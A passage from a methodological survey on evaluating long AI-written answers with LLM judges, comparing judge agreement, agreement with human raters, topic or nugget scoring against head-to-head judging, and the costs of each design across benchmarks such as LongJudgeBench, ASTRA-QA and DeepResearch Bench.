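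Other studies have measured agreement on checklists and topic lists. Individual verdicts tend to be very consistent when the same judge repeats them, and less consistent between judges.

| Study | Material | Repeated runs | Different judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE Atlas* | Answers about software code | Five runs unanimous on 99.2% of criteria | Kappa of 0.75 and 0.84 for two pairs of judges |
| *MÖVE* | Topics extracted from German government documents | Average score varied within a range of 0.011 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 |
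| Rao and Callison-Burch | Research reports | Not measured here | Kappa of 0.53 |

*SWE Atlas* (2026) attributes its high agreement to criteria that each cover one point and make sense on their own. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges compared lists of topics with reference lists. Across all the measures that used an LLM judge, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. Similar scores from repeated runs of one judge are therefore poor evidence that another judge would give the same score.

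Rao and Callison-Burch found that two judges agreed least on the best system's reports (kappa of 0.40) and most on the weakest's (0.65). The weakest reports missed many criteria in ways both judges noticed. Comparing two strong systems could therefore be harder than the overall agreement suggests.

The closest evidence on long reports comes from *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten AI agents wrote Chinese financial research reports on 98 tasks, and two judges checked each report against about 80 yes-or-no criteria. The judges agreed on 85% of verdicts (kappa = 0.71). One judge scored the reports an average of 8 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, but the judges ranked only three of the 45 pairs of agents differently (tau = 0.87).

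From the published averages, we can estimate *J* for this checklist. The gap between the two judges' scores ranged from 6.3 to 9.0 points across the ten agents. Most of it was a general difference in strictness, which cancels when comparing agents. The variance of these ten gaps is 0.96, and half of that, 0.48, is an estimate of *J*. The variance between the agents was about 9.7. This gives:

reliability ceiling = 9.7 / (9.7 + 0.48) = 0.95

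smallest possible detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.48) = 1.9 points

This estimate is rough because it rests on only two judges and ten agents, but it fits the rankings. None of the 28 pairs of agents that the first judge placed more than two points apart changed order with the second judge. A detailed checklist can therefore reach a ceiling close to the one Anand found for head-to-head judging, at least on this kind of report.

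The number of tasks still limited what the evaluation could detect. Claude Opus 5.5 led GLM-5.3 by 2.0 points with the first judge, but the 95% interval ran from −0.7 to 4.7. An agent's average over 98 tasks varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Most of the uncertainty came from which tasks the test happened to include, so adding tasks would narrow the interval.

A much smaller test can be enough to rank systems roughly, but not to tell whether a 2-point lead is real. Li and colleagues found that their nugget scores varied widely on individual topics but ranked systems well across 16 topics, and they cite an earlier estimate that ten are enough.

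Evaluators can estimate *J* for their own topic set in the same way. Two judges score every system on the same questions. The evaluators then subtract one judge's average from the other's for each system and halve the variance of these differences. If the smallest detectable difference is larger than the gap they care about, they need more judges or a clearer topic set before more questions.

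## Agreement with human judges

An LLM judge can agree with people closely or poorly depending on whether it is choosing the more appealing of two chat answers, grading a research report or checking whether a final answer is correct. On answers thousands of words long, agreement is often well below the 80% that made LLM judges popular.

### The 80% figure

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the MT-Bench questions, then asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. On the opening questions, GPT-4 and a person agreed on the winner 85% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time. The answers were short, averaging about 194 tokens, according to Chen and colleagues.

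Those percentages exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Excluding ties removes over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between two people. Including ties also lowers the agreement expected by chance, but not by enough to explain the drop. Using the chance levels given earlier, kappa for GPT-4 is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

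GPT-4's higher agreement doesn't mean it judged better than a person. Suppose each person independently picks the better answer 90% of the time. Two people then agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that is always right agrees with each of them in 90%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still make mistakes.

The agreement rate also depends on which models the judge compares. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which often gave poor answers. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. A team comparing two versions of one system should expect agreement closer to 70%.

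When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores for single answers into preferences, these matched human preferences 85% of the time excluding ties, about as often as its head-to-head judgments did. With ties included, agreement was 60%, partly because scoring answers separately produces more ties.

### How far people agree with each other

Human judges agree with each other less on some kinds of material than on others. In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), two annotators used a reference answer to compare paragraph-length answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.65. The table adds figures from other studies.

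| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Which of two chat answers is better | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |
| Fan and colleagues | Which of two paragraph-length answers is better, given a reference | Kappa of 0.65 |
| Chen and colleagues | Quality of Chinese research reports | 68% |
| Chen and colleagues | Structure, presentation and bias of Chinese and English research reports | Reliability of 0.76 for the average of two people |
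| Huang and Zhou | Overall quality of conference papers | Reliability of 0.33 for one reviewer, 0.66 for the average of about four |

These measures aren't interchangeable, but the last two rows can be converted to the same one. A reliability of 0.76 for the average of two people implies about 0.61 for one person. The annotators who graded the structure and presentation of reports were therefore much more consistent than the conference reviewers, who judged a paper's overall quality.

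Some disagreement is a matter of taste. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

Averaging several people's judgments gives a more dependable standard than a single vote. When a study uses single votes, even a perfect judge will appear to make errors.

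### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, published in June 2026, to test judges on much longer text. Its 1,944 judging tasks come from six datasets, and the outputs average about 9,250 tokens. People with relevant training provided the correct judgments. For example, three experts scored each of the 200 Chinese research reports, and eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared each pair of medical reviews.

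The study tested seven models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes eight judges. Each judge worked in up to four settings:

- **Plain:** the judge sees only the task and the output or outputs.
- **Rubric:** it also sees criteria for the task.
- **Reference:** it sees a reference answer, an expert-written report or other evidence instead of the criteria.
- **Both:** it sees the criteria and the reference.

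The table shows the average accuracy of the eight judges, calculated from the published results.

| Material | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, Chinese | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports, Chinese and English | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
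| Long reasoning with a final answer | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | None available | None available |

Qwen3-Max with a reference did best overall. Its average accuracy, excluding creative writing, rose from 58% in the plain setting to 67%. About half of that gain came from the reasoning task, where the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is correct. Without that task, its average rose from 59% to 64%.

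Across the eight judges, about three quarters of the gain from references came from the reasoning task. On the other material, references raised average accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. On the research reports and surveys, the judges' average rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.40 in the plain setting to 0.37 with a reference, but was 0.44 with a rubric.

Rubrics helped most on the Chinese research reports. The experts had scored these on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions, so suitable criteria direct a judge to what the experts were looking for. But rubrics made judgments of survey content worse, and using both aids was often no better than using one.

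None of this tests a reference topic set directly. A judge given a whole expert report can see what a good answer looks like but still has to decide which of its points matter and how to weigh them. With a topic set, those decisions are already made, so it might help more than the references did in LongJudgeBench.

### Near chance on the head-to-head tasks

Two of the datasets use head-to-head judging. On medical reviews, accuracy ranged from 39% to 60% across all judges and settings. With only 90 pairs, a judge would need to score about 60% for chance to be an unlikely explanation. On creative writing, accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%.

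These results don't show that head-to-head judging is worse than scoring, because each dataset uses only one protocol. The medical and creative writing comparisons were also difficult to judge. The medical annotators compared how insightful the reviews were, while the creative writing pairs were similar in length and free of obvious errors, so they differed mainly in style, creativity and emotional effect.

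Position bias accounts for some of the low scores. Chen and colleagues averaged the results over both answer orders, so a judge that picks the same position both times scores 50% on that pair. In the plain setting, GPT-4o-mini did this on 78.7% of the creative writing pairs, and its accuracy was 51%.

Consistent judges weren't necessarily more accurate. Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory verdicts on only 10.6% of the creative writing pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0%, yet DeepSeek was slightly more accurate, at 58% against 56%. Assuming neither judge had ties or failed calls, DeepSeek was right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdicts were consistent, and Kimi on about 57%.

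### How ties lower the accuracy figures

LongJudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the human one exactly. For research reports, the judge scores each report separately, and the study turns the scores into preferences. If the experts' averages for two reports are 72.3 and 70.1, and the judge gives both reports 8 out of 10, the judge's verdict is a tie, which counts as wrong. The experts' averages will rarely be exactly equal, so nearly every tie lowers the judge's accuracy.

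Suppose a judge gives both answers the same score in 20% of pairs and orders 65% of the others correctly. If ties count as wrong, its accuracy is 0.80 × 65% = 52%. Half credit for ties would make it 62%. Without that credit, a judge that ties equally often and guesses on the rest would average 40%. Chen and colleagues use 50% as the level of random guessing, which is therefore too high for a judge that often gives equal scores.

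On the Chinese and English research reports, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in the plain setting was 35%, which looks worse than guessing. But its Kendall's tau with the annotators was 0.29, so it ordered more pairs correctly than incorrectly. Fewer than 35% of the pairs were therefore reversed, and about 30% or more must have been ties or failed calls.

Failed calls also count as errors. Some calls failed because the prompt was too long for the judge, and others because the judge refused to assess reports on criminal law. Survey prompts were especially long because the judge ranked four surveys at once, which together average about 115,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's accuracy on survey structure fell from 72% with a rubric to 15% with both a rubric and a reference. Its tau with both was close to zero, so ties or failed calls probably explain most of the drop.

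An evaluator who reports accuracy should also report how often the judge produced a tie and how often it failed to answer. When ties are common, a finer scale or an average of several scores helps.

### What judges miss in long reports

Ties and failures don't explain all the errors. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked how to simulate an external electric field for a molecular system whose orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general software instructions, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

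In another case, a user asked about Streamable HTTP, a recently released communication method. The report mainly described a different kind of streaming, but the judge treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, compared with a human score of 5.37.

A topic set could catch the first error if it included a topic about handling the uncertain orientation, and the second if its topics were specific enough to distinguish the two methods. General topics such as "explains the software settings" would lead to the same mistake the judge made.

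Length itself had a less consistent effect. In the plain setting, the four strongest judges tended to be less accurate on longer surveys, longer pieces of reasoning and longer reports in the mixed-language set. Creative writing and medical reviews showed no such pattern. On the Chinese research reports, accuracy peaked at moderate lengths.

### Nugget scores and users' votes

Users vote for whichever answer they like, which may not be the one that covers more nuggets. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested how closely nugget scores match users' votes in the Search Arena dataset. Of its about 7,000 comparisons, they analysed only the 5,103 that had a single question and answer, because a vote on a longer conversation doesn't show which answer the user preferred at each step.

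They called a comparison a tie if the two nugget scores differed by 0.07 or less. With an average of 12.5 nuggets, one fully supported nugget adds about 0.08 to the score, so a lead of one nugget was usually enough to win. They also had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers head to head. The table covers the roughly 3,475 comparisons in which the user picked a winner.

| Result | Nugget scores | Head-to-head judge |
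|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the user | 1,862 (54%) | 2,298 (66%) |
| Opposite winner | 817 (24%) | 1,102 (32%) |
| Tie | 796 (23%) | About 75 (2%) |

The nugget scores matched the user's choice in 54.7% of comparisons when the user preferred the first model and 52.5% when the user preferred the second. The head-to-head judge matched more votes but picked the opposite winner more often, because it almost never declared a tie. Among only the comparisons in which each method produced a winner, the nugget scores matched the user 70% of the time and the judge 68%.

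This shows that the head-to-head judge's advantage came mainly from deciding more cases. It doesn't show that nugget scores are the better method, because they skipped nearly a quarter of the comparisons, and those were probably harder to decide. Users called about 32% of all single-question comparisons ties, counting those where they found both answers bad, while the judge declared a tie in only 4.25%.

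Agreement was somewhat higher on questions that required a lot of knowledge, where nugget scores matched the user's choice 56–59% of the time. Vague questions were more difficult. One user asked only "Potatoes". One answer covered history and nutrition, the other covered cooking and varieties, and the user preferred the one with the lower nugget score. Someone has to decide what the user wanted to know before a list of points can be used to judge which answer is better.

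The researchers also wrote nuggets from the two answers alone, without the web pages. Agreement with users hardly changed, at 54.8% and 52.4%. That helps when sources are missing, but it also suggests that agreement with votes is a weak test of a reference's accuracy, because a nugget based on a false statement could lead to the same verdict as a user who didn't notice the error.

### What a simple model of preference can do

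*LFQA-HP-1M*, published in February 2026, tests whether a few measurable features can predict preferences as well as an LLM judge. The dataset has 1.3 million human preferences. For a sample of 5,074 pairs, the researchers scored each answer on nine features: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. They then fitted a logistic regression:

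log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₉*d*₉

Here *P* is the probability that people prefer the first answer, each *d* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each *w* is that feature's weight.

| Method | Matches human preference |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on nine features | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
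| GPT-4o with the nine features defined in its prompt | 69.8% |

The differences are too small to show which method is better on a test set of about 1,400 pairs. But the regression cannot replace LLM judges, because language models produced several of its inputs, including the scores for coherence, completeness and relevance. It also learned from examples of these preferences, while the LLM judges had none.

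Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. A one-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8 for coherence and 1.5 for completeness, but only 1.05 for factuality, which has a weight of 0.05. The features overlap, so individual weights should be read with some caution. For example, relevance has a negative weight, but people surely don't prefer irrelevant answers.

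The low weight for factuality makes sense because most of the preferences come from online votes. About 70% of the sample is from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it has a higher score than one posted earlier. Voters can easily see whether an answer is clear and complete, but many can't check its claims. The automatic factuality scores may also be too noisy to show a stronger effect.

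A judge that matches 69% of these votes can partly predict what readers like, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise a correct answer. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases (59%).

### Agreement on content

TREC is a stricter test because trained assessors check answers for specific nuggets instead of voting for a favourite. Pradeep and colleagues compared AutoNuggetizer's scores with those of NIST assessors for 45 sets of answers, which we can treat as 45 systems.

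The tau of 0.887 for ranking systems, given earlier, applies when assessors edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets. If there are no ties, the two methods ordered about 56 of the 990 pairs of systems differently. When assessors wrote the nuggets themselves, tau was 0.727, which means about 135 pairs were ordered differently, again assuming no ties.

Part of that gap comes from the number of questions, since 36 had edited nuggets and only 20 had nuggets written from scratch. With only 20 of the questions that had edited nuggets, tau was 0.826. The rest of the gap may be because the drafts influenced the assessors who edited them. The lower figure, for nuggets written from scratch, is the better guide to how well the method would match people working independently, but it is less certain.

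For individual questions, tau averaged 0.490 with edited nuggets, which means the two methods ranked about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. When the researchers pooled the answers to all the questions, tau was only 0.328.

Agreement on answers improved when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers against them. The average tau for individual questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662, and the pooled tau from 0.328 to 0.599. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the nuggets themselves. People with limited time get the most from it by editing the nuggets, leaving the matching to a model, and checking a sample of its verdicts by hand.

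### Close comparisons with a reference answer

An LLM judge comparing two answers head to head can disagree with people even when it has a reference answer. Fan and colleagues collected 7,323 comparisons of paragraph-length answers to questions from Reddit and Chinese examinations. Annotators identified the key information in a reference answer, checked which points each response contained, and chose winners based on that coverage rather than writing style. The LLM judges had the same references.

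Three other people with doctorates matched the annotators' verdicts 79.9% of the time on average. The best LLM judge in the main comparison, o1-mini, matched them 60.9% of the time, and GPT-5 reached 62.5% in a later test. Random guessing would match about 33% of the time, since ties were allowed as a third verdict.

The pairs were deliberately difficult. The human responses had similar marks or vote counts, and the model responses came from two models of similar ability. The gap of about 17 percentage points between people and GPT-5 therefore applies to close comparisons and would probably be smaller for systems that differ more.

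The LLM judges were particularly weak at recognising ties. GPT-4o recognised 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% of those in Chinese, and no other LLM judge in that comparison did better. The judges also often misidentified the key points or failed to penalise irrelevant and incorrect information. Every judge had a reference, so the study can't show how much the reference helped.

Two judges with similar accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B were right on 61.7% and 63.5% of the English comparisons, but their agreement with each other was barely above chance (kappa 0.06). On the Chinese comparisons, their kappa was 0.50.

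### Agreement on correctness

Xian and colleagues collected human ratings of correctness and informativeness, not of preference between answers. The table compares the ROUGE-L correlations given earlier with those for a GPT-4 judge prompted for fine-grained evaluation.

| Questions | GPT-4 judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions based on Wikipedia | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.75 |
| Open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers | 0.55 to 0.84 | −0.14 to 0.29 |

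The LLM judge matched human ratings far better than counting shared words did on open-ended questions, where good answers can use very different words. On the factual questions, counting shared words did at least as well as the LLM judge. The ratings combine correctness with informativeness, so they don't separately measure whether a judge can detect a false claim.

In LongJudgeBench's reasoning task, people labelled each final answer as right or wrong. The eight judges matched these labels 55% of the time without a reference and 82% with one. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar improvement on finance and mathematics questions that the judge couldn't answer itself. A correct reference therefore helps most clearly when the question has a definite answer. There is much less evidence of a similar gain for open-ended reports.

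### Scoring and comparison on academic papers

Huang and Zhou's October 2026 study of conference papers also compared head-to-head judging with scoring. When GPT-4o-mini scored each of the 232 papers from 1 to 10, the rank correlation with reviewers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.41 for Elo ratings from head-to-head judging.

When the researchers used a score of 6 as the pass mark, scoring correctly rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, compared with 66.4% for Elo. Scoring had put 97% of papers between 6 and 8, so nearly all passed. The Elo ratings were more spread out, partly because the researchers had stretched them to fill the scale from 1 to 10.

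They adjusted each method's cut-off so that it rejected the right share of papers, which separated the ranking from the pass mark. They also averaged five scores per paper so that both methods used the same number of calls. Scoring then had a higher correlation (0.48 against 0.41) and a higher kappa (0.30 against 0.23). Its accept-or-reject decisions had been poor because of where it placed the scores, and comparing papers head to head was an expensive way to fix that.

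On the full set of 11,513 papers, one reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the other reviewers' scores, while the best automatic method reached 0.204. The judge had read only abstracts, and the reviewers had access to the papers, so this gap doesn't measure judging ability alone.

The result also depended on the model. The best method with Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of only 0.14. The papers were written by people and scored without a reference, so the figures don't apply to AI-written reports scored against a topic set. But any judge can have the same problem with the pass mark, ranking answers reasonably well while passing nearly all of them. An evaluator who uses a score as a pass mark should set the cut-off on a sample that people have already graded.

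## Deciding when reference-based scoring is enough

An evaluator can rely on reference-based scoring alone if it ranks the systems in the same order as head-to-head judging would, or if they want to measure coverage. Evidence on whether the two protocols agree is mixed, so the choice depends mainly on what the result will be used for and how good the topic set is.

### Whether the two protocols rank systems alike

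For ASTRA-QA, Wang and colleagues compared head-to-head judging with reference-based scoring on 200 questions and reported consistent rankings for five selected systems. The table gives each system's topic F1 and its overall win rate against the next system down, averaged over both answer orders.

| System | Topic F1 | Win rate against the next system |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 62.8% | 53% |
| HippoRAG | 61.7% | 66% |
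| GraphRAG, local search | 55.6% | 69% |
| LightRAG, hybrid mode | 40.8% | 88% |
| KET-RAG | 37.7% | – |

Both protocols rank the systems in the same order, but the margins differ. GraphRAG's local search leads LightRAG's hybrid mode by 15 F1 points and wins 69% of head-to-head comparisons. The hybrid mode leads KET-RAG by only 3 points but wins 88% of comparisons.

The paper's full results for all eleven systems agree less well. The next table shows results from the setting where each system searched only the relevant documents. It gives the number of other systems, out of ten, that each system beat on comprehensiveness, the head-to-head criterion closest to topic coverage.

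| System | Topic F1 | Rivals beaten head to head |
|---|---|---|
| HiRAG | 68.9% | 4 |
| RAPTOR | 64.0% | 9 |
| HippoRAG | 61.7% | 8 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 57.8% | 6 |
| ArchRAG | 55.2% | 10 |
| LightRAG, low mode | 55.0% | 5 |
| LightRAG, high mode | 54.0% | 7 |
| Plain RAG | 45.0% | 1 |
| LightRAG, hybrid mode | 40.7% | 3 |
| KET-RAG | 32.7% | 0 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 23.1% | 2 |

HiRAG had the best F1 but lost to six of the ten other methods in head-to-head comparisons. It won only 1% of its comparisons with ArchRAG and 8% with RAPTOR.

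Wang and colleagues do not report Kendall's tau for these rankings, so the values here are calculated from their tables. The two rankings disagree on the order of 14 of the 55 pairs of systems, which gives a tau of 0.49. Leaving out HiRAG raises it to 0.64. Using recall instead of F1 gives 0.53, and using empowerment instead of comprehensiveness gives 0.56, so the choice among these measures has little effect on the result.

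The five systems in the main comparison rank in the same order on F1 and comprehensiveness, but only 19 of the 462 possible sets of five from the eleven systems show this agreement.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the F1 scores cover all 869 questions, while the win rates cover only the sample of 200. KET-RAG's F1 was 5 points higher on the sample than on the full set, and five of the 14 reversals involve F1 gaps smaller than 5 points. But sampling is unlikely to explain why HiRAG leads LightRAG's low mode by 14 F1 points but loses about 80% of their comparisons.

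There are at least two possible explanations for HiRAG's results. Its answers may mention many of the reference topics briefly while the head-to-head judge rewards detail or length, in which case the head-to-head result could be misleading. Or the topic set may make it too easy to score well, since many of its entries are bare terms that an answer can mention without explaining, in which case the F1 score is misleading. There are no human ratings of these answers to show which explanation is right, but someone with access to the answers could learn a lot from reading 20 of the comparisons HiRAG lost.

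GraphRAG's global search shows the opposite pattern. Its F1 is about half that of plain RAG, yet it wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons with plain RAG on comprehensiveness. The original case for GraphRAG rested on such wins. ASTRA-QA's questions here concern a few known documents, not a whole collection, so the low F1 doesn't refute that case. But the results do show that a judge can rate an answer as more comprehensive even when it covers fewer of the listed topics.

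### Checking verdicts against claim counts

Edge and colleagues had no topic sets for their questions, so they checked the judge's verdicts by counting the factual claims in each answer. A language model split the answers into simple, self-contained claims and removed duplicates, which produced 47,075 claims, or about 31 per answer. They used the number of claims to measure comprehensiveness. To measure diversity, they grouped claims with similar wording and counted the groups.

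The claim counts supported the main result. On news articles, plain RAG averaged 25 claims per answer, and the methods that drew on the whole collection averaged 32 to 34. On podcast transcripts, plain RAG averaged 26.5 and the other methods averaged 31 to 32.

The judge compared each pair of answers five times, and the majority verdict counted. When there was a winner on comprehensiveness, it was also the answer with more claims in 78% of cases. When there was a winner on diversity, the verdict matched the number of groups in 69–70% of cases. But only 33% of comparisons on comprehensiveness and 39% on diversity had a winner, so this check leaves out most of the pairs.

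The head-to-head judge showed a smaller preference for some versions of GraphRAG over a method that summarised the source text directly, with win rates of 57–64%, but the claim counts showed no statistically significant difference between them. Either the judge detected something that counting missed, or it was responding to something other than content.

A claim count is also a weaker check than a topic set, because irrelevant and false claims raise it too. If the padded Eastmere answer added five facts about the history of swimming, its count would rise by five. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would agree with the counts fairly often. The check is still useful when no reference exists, especially if the evaluator compares answers of similar length.

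### The decision, in order

**Is the aim coverage or overall preference?** A team that wants to know whether its system tells users what they need should measure coverage. A topic score is only indirect evidence of which system people would rather use. In Search Arena, nugget scores matched just over half of users' choices. Head-to-head judging comes closer to measuring preference, though a sample of real users is better still.

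**Can someone build a sound reference?** One way to find out is to have two people who know the subject independently list the points that answers to ten questions should cover. If they mostly agree on the vital points, a topic set is feasible. If their lists differ but both are reasonable, the questions are too open for a single list.

In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4's scores for single texts matched human ratings when a question has many good answers, with and without a human-written reference.

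| Task | Tau without a reference | Tau with a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Summarisation | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Describing data in words | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Story endings | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The reference helped most with translation, where good answers tend to resemble each other, and it made judgments of story endings worse. A good ending can have nothing in common with the reference. These texts were short and had complete references. A topic list allows more variation in wording, but scoring against it can still penalise an answer that takes a different but equally good approach.

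By the earlier cost estimates, a topic set usually isn't worth building to compare two systems once, but the case for building one is much stronger with five or more systems or many later versions. Using an existing topic set avoids most of the cost, provided developers haven't tuned their systems to it.

Topic scores may be enough if the gap between two systems is well above the smallest difference the scores can detect. When the scores are close, head-to-head judging may reveal a difference that the topics miss. The F1 scores of ArchRAG and of LightRAG's low and high modes were within 1.2 points of each other, yet ArchRAG won 77% of comparisons with the low mode and about 70% with the high mode. Before acting on such a result, the evaluator should check whether the winner's answers are simply longer.

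**Does style matter?** Topic scores barely reflect organisation or tone. If these matter only as a minimum standard, a person can read a sample of answers and reject any system whose answers are hard to follow. If the evaluation is meant to compare systems on these qualities, it needs head-to-head judgments with a separate verdict for each quality.

The table applies these questions to some common situations.

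| Situation | Suitable protocol |
|---|---|
| A team tests weekly versions of a system that answers questions from its own manuals | Topic scoring, with a list that people have checked |
| A company chooses once between two writing assistants | Head-to-head judging in both orders, plus a trial with users |
| Organisers run a benchmark for future research systems | Topic scoring, with an unpublished topic set |
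| Researchers compare a new method with several close rivals | Topic scoring for all, then head-to-head judging of the leaders |
| A publisher compares story-writing systems | Head-to-head judging, mainly by people |

### Topics drawn from comparisons

An evaluator can combine the two protocols. In Dietz and colleagues' method, head-to-head judging produces the topic list, and later systems need only be scored against it.

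After the comparisons, the method ranks the answers by wins minus losses and works through the pairs from the best answers down, ignoring ties. For each pair, a model compares both answers with the questions already on the list and adds a new question only if the existing ones miss what made the winner better. The process stops when the list reaches 20 questions or after 100 pairs, whichever comes first.

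For the Eastmere pair, this might produce the question "What did the council do with the site?", because only the concise answer mentions the sale. The prompt rules out general questions about quality, such as "Is the answer well written?", so if an answer won only on style, the model has no suitable question to write and may ask about a minor fact instead.

It is important to start with the best answers, because lists made from random pairs produced system rankings that agreed significantly less with those of NIST's assessors. Dietz and colleagues also found that no method of writing nuggets was best on every TREC evaluation. On one set of reports, their method's ranking correlated with the official ranking by nugget coverage (tau 0.70) but not with the ranking by citation support (tau −0.01), so citations still need a separate check.

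A judge grades an answer from 0 to 5 on each question, and in many of the tests, scoring the answer by its highest grade alone gave the best results. That may help to rank systems, but it doesn't measure coverage, because an answer can get full marks for dealing with one question well. The share of questions with a grade of 4 or 5 is easier to interpret.

Dietz and Yang entered the method in a shared task whose official ranking combined nugget coverage with citation support. The method's tau against that ranking was 0.39 using the highest grade and 0.36 using the share of questions with a grade of 4 or 5. The organisers' own automatic judge reached 0.64. Dietz and Yang warn that circularity is a risk here too.

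### References that adapt to the answer

Zhang and colleagues handle questions with many good answers by giving each answer its own reference. A language model revises the answer to improve it on the chosen criterion, and the judge grades the original against the revised version. To compare two answers, they have the model revise one, chosen at random, using the other as guidance.

The table shows how often GPT-4's head-to-head verdicts matched human preferences on three sets of general requests. One set, LLMBar, includes answers that look good but don't follow the instructions. The fixed reference was GPT-4's own answer to each request.

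| Test set | No reference | Fixed reference | Revised answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

The method also made verdicts less dependent on answer order on LLMBar, where swapping the answers changed 17.9% of verdicts without a reference, 11.2% with a fixed reference and 7.9% with a revised answer. On AlpacaFarm the method made almost no difference, with 20.0% of verdicts changing without a reference and 19.9% with a revised answer.

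Each judgment takes two calls, one to revise and one to judge. A majority vote over three judgments without a reference did worse on all three sets, so the extra call alone doesn't explain the improvement.

This method suits open-ended requests better than questions about particular facts. A model without information about Eastmere can improve the padded answer's wording, but it can't add the sale of the site unless the other answer mentions it. The reference also changes from answer to answer, so systems have no common list of points to cover. For research reports, having a model rewrite thousands of words before each judgment would add considerably to the cost.

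### Scoring relative to a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that falls between a topic set and a fixed baseline. It has 100 research tasks in 22 fields. For each task, the judge writes and weights criteria under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability.

The judge then reads the system's report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion. If *S* is the system's weighted score and *R* is the reference's, the final score is

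relative score = 100 × *S* / (*S* + *R*)

A score of 50 means the two reports are equally good. If the reference scores 8 out of 10, a report that scores 6 gets 42.9 and one that scores 5 gets 38.5. Small gaps on this scale can therefore represent larger gaps in the judge's original scores.

Du and colleagues adopted this approach because judges tended to give uniformly high scores when they read each report on its own. They tested it on 50 Chinese tasks with reports from four systems and measured how often the method gave the higher score to the report that human experts preferred.

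| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Simple scoring prompt | 58.9% |
| Task-specific criteria without a reference report | 66.6% |
| Same criteria for every task, with a reference report | 68.3% |
| Full method with the two reports in reverse order | 69.6% |
| Full method without weights | 71.1% |
| Full method | 71.3% |

Experts agreed with each other on 68.4% of pairs. Both the criteria and the reference seem to help, while the weights make almost no difference. But four systems and 50 tasks give only 300 pairs of reports, so gaps of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

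The method needs one scoring call per report and cost an average of $0.13 per query with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. With o4-mini, it cost $0.04 and agreed with experts on 70.9% of pairs, almost as often as with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The choice of reference could affect the result. Google's Gemini-based research system wrote the reference reports and also ranked first, scoring 48.9 to 47.0 for OpenAI's system. The judge was a Gemini model too. The ranking may be correct, but a judge from another company would be a useful check.

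Researchers were still using this scoring method in 2026. *FS-Researcher* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, while *Dr.Credit* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so their scores are not directly comparable even though both come from the same benchmark.

One evaluation can also use both kinds of reference. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses relative scoring together with DeepResearch Bench II, which has 9,430 criteria for 132 tasks, or about 71 per task. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria, or about three hours per task. *FS-Researcher* combines relative scoring with a head-to-head test against a fixed baseline, with the reports in random order.

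### A two-stage plan for eight systems

Suppose an evaluator has eight systems, 300 questions and a topic set for each question. The evaluator wants to find the system with the best coverage, but readers also care about how the answers are organised. A sensible plan is to score all eight systems against the topics and then compare the top three head to head, showing each pair of answers in both orders.

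The table uses the earlier estimates of 767 tokens for a topic-scoring call and 1,665 for a head-to-head call.

| Design | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Topic scoring for eight systems | 2,400 | 1.8 million |
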